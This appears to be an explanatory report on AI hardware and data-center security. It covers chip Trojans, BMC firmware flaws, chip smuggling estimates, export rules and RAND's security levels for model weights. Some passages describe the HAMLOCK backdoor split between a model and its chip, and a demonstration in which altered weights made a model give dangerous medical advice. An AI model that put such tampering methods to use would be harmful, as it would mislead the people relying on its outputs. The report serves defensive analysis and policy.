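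Microscope inspection also destroys the chip, so a buyer can only inspect a sample. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a foundry could use a separate photomask to alter just part of a batch. Suppose it alters 5 chips out of 100 and the buyer destroys 5 at random. The chance that the sample misses all the altered chips is C(95,5)/C(100,5), or about 77%, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The buyer would have to destroy 45 chips for a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the foundry alters 5% of a batch of 10,000, destroying only 59 chips gives the same chance. But if an attacker needs only a handful of altered chips in a batch that large, the sample would still very likely miss them.

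*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) describes X-ray methods that might image a chip's wiring without destroying it. Such methods would remove the need to sample, but the research is at an early stage.

Only some of the laboratory work on Trojans targets AI directly. The clearest case is *HAMLOCK*, an attack that splits a backdoor between a model and its chip. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) reports that, with the doctored chip, the simplest version of the attack made the model misclassify every image containing the trigger, on all four test datasets. Without the chip, the same model got fewer than 1% of those images wrong, and two tools for spotting tampered models did not flag it. Retraining the model did not remove the backdoor. However, the attack assumes custom chips for phones, cars and similar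 devices, and the image classifiers tested are much simpler than a large language model running across many accelerators.

### The controller that manages the server

Most servers contain a second, smaller computer called a baseboard management controller (BMC). Administrators use it to restart the server, check its temperature or install firmware remotely, which helps a small staff manage thousands of servers. The BMC works independently of the main operating system. According to Guo and Tomlinson, it can change startup settings, apply firmware updates and control how the server boots. Whoever controls the BMC can therefore replace the software that every later security check depends on.

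NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working attacks in a widely used BMC firmware package from the vendor AMI. NVIDIA's researchers got from the BMC into the server's operating system without a password for it. They could also write to the memory chip that holds the startup settings and switch off the secure boot check. NVIDIA's DGX H100, a server built for AI, also relies on a BMC.

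Operators should keep these controllers on a separate network, but many do not. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Lava found 36,872 of them reachable from the public internet. About two-thirds gave out password hashes, which can be used to guess passwords, without requiring a login. The researchers tested two machines at a US company that rents out graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip most AI runs on, and recovered both passwords. The company's policy allowed such tests, and the company fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

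Manufacturers that share firmware code can also share its vulnerabilities. In August 2026 the security researcher HD Moore disclosed 123 vulnerabilities in baseboard management controllers (BMCs), affecting eight vendors, according to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*. One was in OpenBMC, an open-source project whose code runs in products from Supermicro, NVIDIA, Intel and Google. A buyer who switches server makers to avoid a flaw may therefore get the same flaw from the new one.

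An attacker who reaches this layer can change a model's output. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes an October 2026 demonstration on an NVIDIA platform by Eclypsium, a hardware security company. In one scenario, its researchers remotely altered a model's weights, which greatly raised the probability the model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, the output of a model running on the tampered hardware advised a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute, but it required network access to the BMC or another support chip, and certain protections had to be off. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block them. Two outside experts found the work credible, and one called it fundamentally the same as earlier attacks on computer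 memory. The attack leaves the stored model file intact, so checking the file's signature would not detect it.

### Cases found outside the laboratory

Attackers have exploited server firmware. Researchers have documented iLOBleed, malware that infects the BMC firmware of some HPE servers, and have tied it to destructive attacks. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added a flaw in AMI's BMC software to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalog, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. Eclypsium discovered the flaw and sells protection against such attacks, but CISA listed it on its own evidence. SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns AMI BMC Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild* lists HPE, Asus, Asrock and Lenovo products as affected and notes that an attacker could install malware or damage the main board. Neither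 case is known to involve AI servers, and the AMI flaw was accidental and shipped with the product.

The best-known report of a planted component remains unconfirmed. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Amazon and Apple had found tiny malicious chips on server boards made in China for Supermicro. Both companies denied it. Hackaday's *Malicious Component Found on Server Motherboards Supplied to Numerous Companies* (2018) notes that Bloomberg named no sources. A hardware expert told Hackaday that the method was believable, but the site reworded its article after publication because nobody had independently verified that such servers were in use.

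Even after a weakness is confirmed, it may be unclear whether anyone intended it. Eclypsium found that the firmware in hundreds of Gigabyte PC models downloaded and ran programs insecurely at startup. Infosecurity Magazine's *Potential Backdoor in Gigabyte PCs Exposes Supply Chain Risks* quotes Jeff Williams, a software security executive, who argues that a clever saboteur would plant a flaw that looks like a mistake, and that investigators may never be able to tell it from a real one.

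No hidden circuit in an AI chip appears to have been publicly confirmed. This is weak evidence that none exists, since few buyers could afford to look and the available methods miss some changes even on older chips. Still, firmware is the more urgent problem for most operators, because an attacker who can get in through an exposed BMC has little reason to corrupt a foundry, which would take far more effort.

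### The hardware root of trust

The main defense against altered firmware is a hardware root of trust, a component that the rest of the system relies on and that nobody can change after manufacture. In a typical design, the chip maker fixes a small program and a cryptographic key, or the key's fingerprint, in the silicon. This program runs first when the machine starts, and it starts the next piece of firmware only if that firmware's signature is valid. Each piece then checks the next in the same way, up to the operating system. The root of trust can also sign reports about the machine for outsiders, which is the basis of remote attestation.

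Signature checking stops an attacker who swaps in unsigned firmware, but a signature shows only who approved the code. If the approved firmware contains a flaw, as AMI's did, it still passes the check and runs.

A root of trust also cannot prove that nobody tampered with it during manufacture. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, made the underlying argument in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, with two secret additions. Whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords at login, it inserted a backdoor. Whenever it compiled a new version of itself, it inserted both additions again. The attacker could then delete the additions from the compiler's source code, so that anyone who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong. Compiling that clean source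 would still bring the backdoor back, because the only compiler available was the corrupt one. Thompson concluded that inspecting source code cannot protect people from untrusted tools, and that such tampering gets harder to detect at lower levels of the machine.

The root of trust is at the lowest level. If a foundry altered the comparison circuit so that it also accepted an attacker's signature, the attacker's firmware would pass every later check and the machine would report no problem. Adding a circuit to detect tampering does not solve this, because a malicious manufacturer could alter that circuit too, as *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) points out. Chip design software poses almost the same problem Thompson described, since it translates readable descriptions into layouts much as a compiler translates source code.

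Unlike a corrupt compiler, which copies its additions into every new version of itself, a hidden circuit stays in one design, and the attacker has to insert it again in the next. People can also examine a chip with instruments its maker did not supply. So the evidence about a root of trust has to come from outside the chip, through inspection of samples, control of the factory or competing suppliers.

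### Trusted by whom?

Most buyers never need that evidence. A bank that rents AI servers has already decided to rely on NVIDIA and TSMC, and the root of trust means it does not also have to rely on everyone who handled the server's firmware afterwards.

Governments place the trust boundary in different places. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, written for Western policymakers, calls Chinese-made components especially risky but acknowledges that products from elsewhere may also be vulnerable. It recommends moving the supply of key components out of China. A Chinese official could apply the same reasoning to processors designed in California. The dispute over whether location checks in exported chips are backdoors is similar.

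Hardware is hardest to trust when two rivals have to rely on the same machine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a treaty that limits the training of large models. Each country would declare what its data centers had computed, and a verifier would rerun a sample of that work to check whether the results matched. Both countries would have to trust the verifier's machines to compute honestly and to leak nothing about the models. A hidden circuit could falsify the results or leak information about the models. The report calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and says existing AI chips are probably not secure enough against well-resourced states.

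One of its proposals would attach a separate secure processor to each AI chip, to record samples of the chip's memory and control which other chips it can communicate with. The report estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. The separate processor might also help with inspection. Two governments could agree on a simple design, have it made on an older process without lookalike cells, and each destructively inspect a random sample, though the AI chip itself would remain a concern.

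Another option relies less on what the chips report. Inspectors could limit the bandwidth of the cables between groups of chips, leaving enough for a model to answer questions in text but too little for the groups to train a large model together. They would need access to the building and have to keep watching the cables, but would not need to see any code.

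## Selling and shipping chips

A server built exactly as designed can still reach a buyer who may not lawfully have it. The United States has required a license to export the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022 and refuses most applications by default, according to *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* by C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade. Scarcity makes diversion profitable, with smuggled hardware reselling for perhaps one and a half or two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

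### Who checks the buyer

Chips usually change hands several times before anyone uses them. Each seller deals mainly with its own customer and relies on that customer to find out what happens to the chips next.

| Sale | Who checks the buyer | What the check relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, from chip maker to server maker | The chip maker | The server maker's account of where its servers go |
| Servers, from server maker to distributor or cloud company | The server maker's compliance team | Papers that name the end user, and occasional visits |
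| Servers, from distributor to the next buyer | The distributor, if anyone | Often just the buyer's word |
| Computing time, from cloud company to tenant | The cloud company | Company registers and what the tenant discloses about its owners |
| Any export that needs a license | The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department | The license application, and sometimes an inspection afterwards |

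US rules require exporters to trace end users throughout the supply chain, but C4ADS finds gaps in enforcement, especially at resellers. Site visits are a stronger check than paperwork, but they are no guarantee. One $120 million order, arranged by a broker who calls himself William, was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by NVIDIA staff. Epoch AI still counts 2,400 of William's chips among those that allegedly reached China.

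Document checks stop some orders. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a US case against three people who allegedly used false end-user certificates naming buyers in Thailand. In October 2023, one of them ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of which contained chips that needed a license for export to China. The seller's compliance controls blocked the sale. A later order for 500 servers also failed.

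### The Super Micro case

The alleged Super Micro scheme was harder to stop because two of the accused worked for the seller. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang held a senior post in the Taiwan office. According to the indictment, summarized in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they told executives of a Southeast Asian company what to order. Super Micro shipped the servers to its own facilities in Taiwan and then on to the buyer. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly wrote false records naming the buyer as the end user so that Super Micro's compliance team would approve the orders.

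The defendants later allegedly staged thousands of non-working replica servers, first for Super Micro's own audit in August 2025 and then for a Commerce Department inspection. Before the inspection, the contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun and a broker used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. An inspector checking serial numbers against the shipping list would have found matches, but switching on a random sample would have exposed the replicas at once.

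A check on the buyer's buildings could have raised suspicion earlier and more cheaply. According to a passage of the indictment quoted by Epoch AI, the buyer had no capacity to store or use so many servers. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that the buyer supplied one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025. AI servers need a lot of electricity, so a seller can ask which data center will house them and whether its power supply is big enough.

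Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including obstruction of justice, according to The Indian Express. The court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). The claims about Liaw and Chang remain allegations. Super Micro is not a defendant and says that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

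### Three routes into China

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a C4ADS investigation, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to map three routes by which restricted NVIDIA chips probably reach China.

One route runs through universities and research institutes, which bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were often a small part of a large contract, and the suppliers were regional resellers with no known license to sell NVIDIA products. For instance, C4ADS found that a state institute for communications research had bought four A100 chips for a "refined communications management platform". The supplier was not an authorized NVIDIA distributor. These records are good evidence of who bought the chips but weaker evidence of smuggling, because a reseller could have imported an A100 lawfully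 before the October 2022 restrictions and kept it in stock.

Another route, transshipment, sends goods through a third country to hide their destination. Kondi identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. US court cases follow the same pattern. Prosecutors in Florida say two men used a fake real estate company in Tampa to send 400 A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia, Gerut reports. The Dallas Express reports that in Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to unlawfully exporting at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips from that case as having reached China.

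The last route depends on opaque ownership. Kondi's example is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware, about 300 times the value of the other two routes combined. According to Kondi, its ultimate owners may have ties to China. This finding is weaker than the others because it concerns who controls the importer and does not trace any chips across a border.

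Whether a sale breaks the law also depends on the country. Malaysia has required permits to export or transship advanced US chips since July 2025. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), but it does prosecute fraud and dishonesty. In November 2026 Singapore prosecutors brought 41 charges against a Chinese executive whose two companies had bought 917 servers from a local supplier, Aperia International. The prosecutors allege that the companies had reason to link the servers to criminal activity by Aperia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. An American exporter therefore cannot assume that local police will stop a shipment that US law forbids.

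### Counting chips, and the Megaspeed gap

Counting is the simplest test for diversion. An auditor takes the number of chips a company received and subtracts those it can show:

missing chips = chips received − chips found − chips lawfully passed on

The reported figures for Megaspeed come from press investigations that Epoch AI quotes. By November 2025 the company had imported at least 136,000 graphics processors, and NVIDIA had cataloged Megaspeed-owned equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. If Megaspeed passed none on, the calculation is:

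136,000 − 86,000 − 0 = 50,000 missing chips

That is about 37% of the imports, too large a share for a few miscounted racks to explain. But the gap could still have innocent causes, because each number in the formula can be wrong or out of date:

- The two counts may have different dates. Servers that arrived after NVIDIA's visits would appear only in the import figure.
- Some servers may have been in warehouses, in transit or away for repair.
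- Megaspeed may have lawfully sold servers, or transferred them to a customer, in which case the zero is wrong.
- Customs records may count a server twice if one Megaspeed company imported it and an affiliate in another country imported it again.
- The units may differ. Some NVIDIA products combine several processors, and NVIDIA's figure is an "equivalent", not a plain count.

An auditor could test most of these explanations by matching serial numbers, since a chip that crossed two borders has the same number at both. A resale would leave invoices and a new owner who could show the chips. The count can also miss a diversion, because dummy servers, or real ones moved between sites ahead of the inspectors, would raise the number of chips found.

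Who counts the chips matters because NVIDIA, which sold hardware to Megaspeed, has a commercial interest in finding it all in place. On November 12, 2026, Megaspeed said it had hired a US law firm to take a complete inventory but did not disclose how many processors it owns, according to Tom's Hardware. The inventory will be more convincing if outsiders can check the serial numbers.

Governments have acted slowly on the case. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for sales records in May 2025. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that NVIDIA put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list the next month. US officials also checked the company in person in Singapore that June, with help from local police, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Commerce added Megaspeed to its Entity List 17 months later,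 on November 23, 2026. Suppliers now need a special license to send it US-regulated technology, and The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* notes that Commerce will probably refuse them. The list also names six related firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, presumably because Megaspeed could otherwise order through them.

A listing reflects a judgment of risk, not a conviction. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has said there is no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware left the country, though the trade ministry is still investigating. The missing 50,000 chips justify an investigation but do not yet prove diversion.

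### Estimating the total

Court cases cover only detected smuggling. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI measured the flow at two points, where chips leave lawful supply chains and where sellers offer them in China. In theory the two estimates should agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a user. Both are in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power equal to one NVIDIA H100 chip.

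The diversion estimate starts from alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scales it up to account for undetected cases. The median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The estimate depends heavily on two cases and an uncertain detection rate. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up about 89% of the computing power on the list, so the outcome of those two investigations could change the list's total a great deal. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing Megaspeed chips were diverted. The detection rate matters even more. Epoch AI's median guess is 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If known cases brought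 200,000 H100-equivalents into China, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 250,000, and a rate of 10% would imply 2 million.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It takes these ranges from an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. Epoch AI then adds chips that users import directly, which gives a median estimate of about 700,000 chips. Journalists can find sellers because the trade is legal inside China and sellers want customers, but they know much less about how many chips each seller sells, so this estimate has the longer upper tail.

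| Estimate | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by repeatedly drawing a value from each and averaging them, with more weight on diversion. The combined median is still closer to the resale figure because both distributions have long upper tails, and an occasional very high draw from either pulls the average up. Averaging also narrows the interval, since a high draw from one estimate is often paired with a low draw from the other. The narrower interval is reasonable if the two estimates err independently, but they share some cases and could both be affected by the same reporters' blind spots. The true uncertainty is probably wider than the combined interval suggests.

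If the median estimate is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and 3% of the world's. Other estimates are similar. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 194,000 to 1.3 million. This agreement is only weak evidence, because Zakaria's estimate and Epoch AI's resale estimate both build on the CNAS study.

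Trade statistics offer a more independent check. According to a September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price per unit of computing power that Epoch AI assigns to the Super Micro servers. One plausible reason for the mismatch is that smugglers have to hide shipments from Malaysian and American officials but have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs.

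Trade statistics can also disagree without any smuggling. China may record a server as Malaysian because a factory there built it, while Malaysia records it as an export to Hong Kong or Singapore because it ships there first. Import values usually include freight and insurance, but these could not explain a sixfold difference. Not every server contains restricted chips, either. Epoch AI describes the pattern as "consistent with" smuggling, and the totals support little more than that. Adding the $3.2 billion to the known cases could count some servers twice.

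### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip could also help to show where it is. In a location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server measures how long the reply took. Light in ordinary optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a 10-millisecond round trip gives:

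maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip must be within about 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, this rules out China, because even the island province of Hainan is about 2,000 km away. The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a chip there would have to reply within 1.4 milliseconds to prove that it had not crossed the border.

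Real networks are slower than this calculation assumes because cables take detours, and routers and the signing step add delay. Five extra milliseconds would add 500 km to the maximum distance. An honest operator might then be unable to prove that a chip is in the right country, so a slow reply is not evidence of smuggling. An operator can delay a signal but cannot make it travel faster than light, which makes a fast reply much stronger evidence that the chip is nearby. Still, radio links and hollow fibers carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would use a limit of 1,500 km for the 10-millisecond reply.

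The check also relies on the secret key staying inside the chip. A thief who extracted it could have a computer near the server reply on behalf of a chip in another country. Chips that are switched off or disconnected do not reply, so a missing reply does not show whether a chip is in storage or has been smuggled. Someone has to decide how long a chip may go without replying before an inspector visits.

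In December 2025, NVIDIA announced monitoring software that can estimate a chip's location from such delays, starting with its Blackwell generation. The software helps an honest data center show regulators where its chips are, but customers choose whether to install it, and a smuggler would not.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a means of location verification and require sellers to report signs of diversion. Gerut lists it among the bills before Congress in May 2026, and it does not appear to have become law since. In *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*, Jacobs notes that industry leaders doubt such measures would fully curb the illicit trade.

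China regards such features as a possible backdoor, a hidden way for outsiders to get into a system. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company designed for the Chinese market. NVIDIA replied that its chips contain no backdoors and no "kill switches" for disabling them remotely, and argued that building them in would give hackers a target.

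Whether a location check counts as a backdoor depends on what else it can do. A signed reply to a random number reveals the chip's identity and rough distance, but no data or model. A command that let the seller shut the chip down would be more like a backdoor, since anyone who stole the seller's credentials could use it too. The Chinese objection has some merit even against the simple version, because a buyer cannot easily verify that the firmware does only what the seller claims. Publishing the code for the check would help if buyers could also confirm that their chips run it.

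### Renting chips abroad

Checking chips' locations or counting them does not help when the chips are where they should be and the user is in another country. The Wall Street Journal reported one such case in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia that March with hard drives full of training data, planning to build AI models on NVIDIA chips in local data centers and take the models home. Their company had earlier signed the rental agreement through a subsidiary in Singapore. As Singapore tightened its scrutiny, the data center asked the company to register a Malaysian entity instead, Tom's Hardware reports.

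Such rentals were generally lawful at the time because US rules restricted the movement of chips, not their remote use, so Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes them. On November 16, 2026, BIS released a rule to close the gap. According to *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, exporters now need a license if they know that chips are going to a data center anywhere in the world that gives companies headquartered in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries.

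Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* gives a similar figure of 750.

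The threshold applies to a single data center or to several that share workloads, so a company cannot avoid it by splitting one job between linked buildings. A company that rents from unconnected operators might keep each rental below the threshold. The rule also covers a middleman elsewhere who trains a model for a Chinese client, but it exempts systems that only recommend products or content. Data centers that already serve such customers on a large scale have 90 days to obtain a license, a deadline that CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* puts at mid-February 2027.

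The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who rents them. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files monthly reports. The rule also formally revokes an earlier framework that was never enforced and included export controls on model weights.

Enforcement now depends on the data center knowing who its tenants are. A&O Shearman notes that foreign data centers are expected to look for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, and that an exporter must treat a refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign. A locally registered tenant with an undisclosed Chinese parent could still pass these checks. Payment records, where remote logins come from, and where finished models are sent might reveal the parent, but the data center holds most of that evidence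 and earns money from the tenant.

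## The data center and the theft of weights

Training a large model can occupy a data center for months, but the resulting weights may fit on a single hard drive. A thief who copies them avoids the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

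### Four zones inside the data center

The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson divides the computers in an AI data center into four zones: computing, data storage, access and management. The zones come from an earlier NIST model of scientific supercomputers. Tracing one set of weights through the zones shows where someone could copy it.

Training takes place in the computing zone, on servers with many accelerators. The weights are held in memory beside the processors, which constantly exchange partial results over fast internal networks. If several customers share the hardware and the operator does not clear the memory properly after a job, the next customer may be able to read the leftover data.

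Hardware fails so often that a training program regularly saves its progress to the data storage zone as a checkpoint. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study by the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. A long training run can leave many copies, and a thief needs only one from late in the run. According to the study, existing security standards do not cover checkpoints well enough.

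The access zone connects the data center to the outside world and checks the identity of users and administrators. It has two exits through which weights could be stolen. An AI gateway passes customers' requests to the servers that run the model and returns the answers. A data transfer node moves large files in and out at high speed. Answers are small, so a terabyte leaving through the gateway in one night should look odd, but the transfer node routinely handles files of that size. Guo and Tomlinson note that high-security data centers can limit the rate of traffic in both directions.

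Administrators use the management zone to configure the servers, schedule jobs, manage accounts and collect logs. The weights don't have to pass through this zone, but an intruder who controls it could gain access to the other three zones and perhaps hide the evidence. The management zone also connects to the controllers whose firmware can undermine a server. The Foundation for American Innovation therefore recommends giving the management network the highest level of protection.

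Spotting a theft is harder in an AI data center than in an ordinary one. Conventional tools inspect traffic at the perimeter, but the heaviest traffic in AI training stays inside the data center and may move too fast to inspect. Operators may also hesitate to stop a suspicious training run, because every lost hour of computing is expensive.

Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the personnel to a separate effort. They discuss insiders and tampered parts as threats to the computers, but the four zones alone have no place for a guard who lets a stranger in or a technician who walks out with a disk. NIST accepted comments on the draft until September 25, 2026, so the final version may differ.

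### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's framework covers people and buildings as well as computers, and much of the later work on protecting weights builds on it. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways for a thief to get closer to the weights. These range from exploiting outdated software to bribing an employee to taking over the building by military force. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought the attack likely to emerge, or if several experts knew of unpublicized cases.

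The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker. Eight of the 38 vectors are probably infeasible for the three weakest classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. Each of RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) describes a system that should stop one class of attacker, and each includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Example of a measure |
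|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Encrypt the weights and log who accesses them |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Keep the weights on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has fewer resources but more access | Let staff use the weights only in ways that make copying hard |
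| SL4 | A leading state hacking group on a standard operation | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Limit all outgoing data in hardware |
| SL5 | A top state on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Store the weights on a network with no outside connection |

A system at SL3 also needs two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. SL4 needs four such layers and SL5 needs eight. RAND writes that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but is more cautious about SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

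The levels are expert judgments, and the experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A single scale also hides differences between attackers. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level, so a company could meet SL2 and still lose its weights to a disgruntled engineer.

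The attacker classes may also become outdated, because RAND defined them by people, time and money. Nevo, one of the RAND researchers, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national program, that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. A small criminal group with capable AI agents might then do the work of a much larger team, so a system that was adequate against such a group in 2024 might no longer be secure enough.

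### The levels developers meet today

Evidence about which levels developers meet today is mostly indirect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, extends the framework from weights to research ideas. It states that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. Many experts RAND interviewed for the 2024 report had a similar impression. In that report, RAND also judged SL5 impossible at the time.

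The SL5 Task Force, a group of engineers and security specialists, wants AI companies to be able to reach the top level by 2028 or 2029. This timetable suggests that none has reached it yet, and the task force is well placed to judge because security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to its work.

Companies are hard to compare because they have no common test. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, developers and data center operators either treat an AI facility like any other data center or improvise their own controls. Two companies that both claimed SL3 could mean quite different things by it. The leading developers are probably in the lower half of the scale, but this estimate is based on impressions and plans, not on published tests of named companies.

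### Designs for the highest level

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the task force's first draft of the standard. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and persuading chip makers to add security features, because a company has to start on these well before it needs them.

The design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. It can span several sites, and traffic between them passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. The network contains "weight enclaves", smaller isolated areas that hold the protected models and the machines that train and run them. Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave, and nobody can develop code there interactively. Researchers, or AI models doing research, run their experiments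 elsewhere on the network.

Each enclave must fit within one facility. Hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave, and larger transfers must use encrypted physical media such as disks. The rooms have no windows unless safety rules require them, and shielding blocks radio signals that could reveal what the machines are doing. Two authorized people must be present at all times.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge weak points in their draft. They doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough to counter a major state without government help. They also require companies to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks on the models, but say the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated adversaries. Limiting outgoing data would not help against these attacks, because they arrive in the incoming data.

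RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a narrower design, for facilities that only run finished models. The design separates the system into strictly isolated parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically limit data to flowing in one direction. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the designs of the most important components meet their specifications.

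RAND now says that such a facility could reach SL5 with proven technology, two years after calling that level impossible. Its assessment changed largely because the facility has a narrower job. In 2024 RAND was considering organizations that also train models, do research and serve customers over the internet. The new design has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It is still a proposal, and RAND suggests detailed design and prototyping as the next step.

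### How long it takes to copy the weights

The size of the weights gives the defender an advantage, because a large file takes time to send. The time needed is:

time = size ÷ unnoticed outgoing rate

Two terabytes are 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, a thief could send them in 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit (a million bits) per second, it would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days, and in that time someone may notice the traffic, close the account or fix the flaw that let the thief in.

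The rate in the formula is how fast a thief can send data without being noticed. It may be much lower than the connection allows, because the transfer has to blend in with ordinary traffic. Monitoring therefore slows a theft down, but only if it works. A hardware limit, such as a cable with a fixed maximum data rate, holds even if the monitoring fails or the intruder controls every computer behind it.

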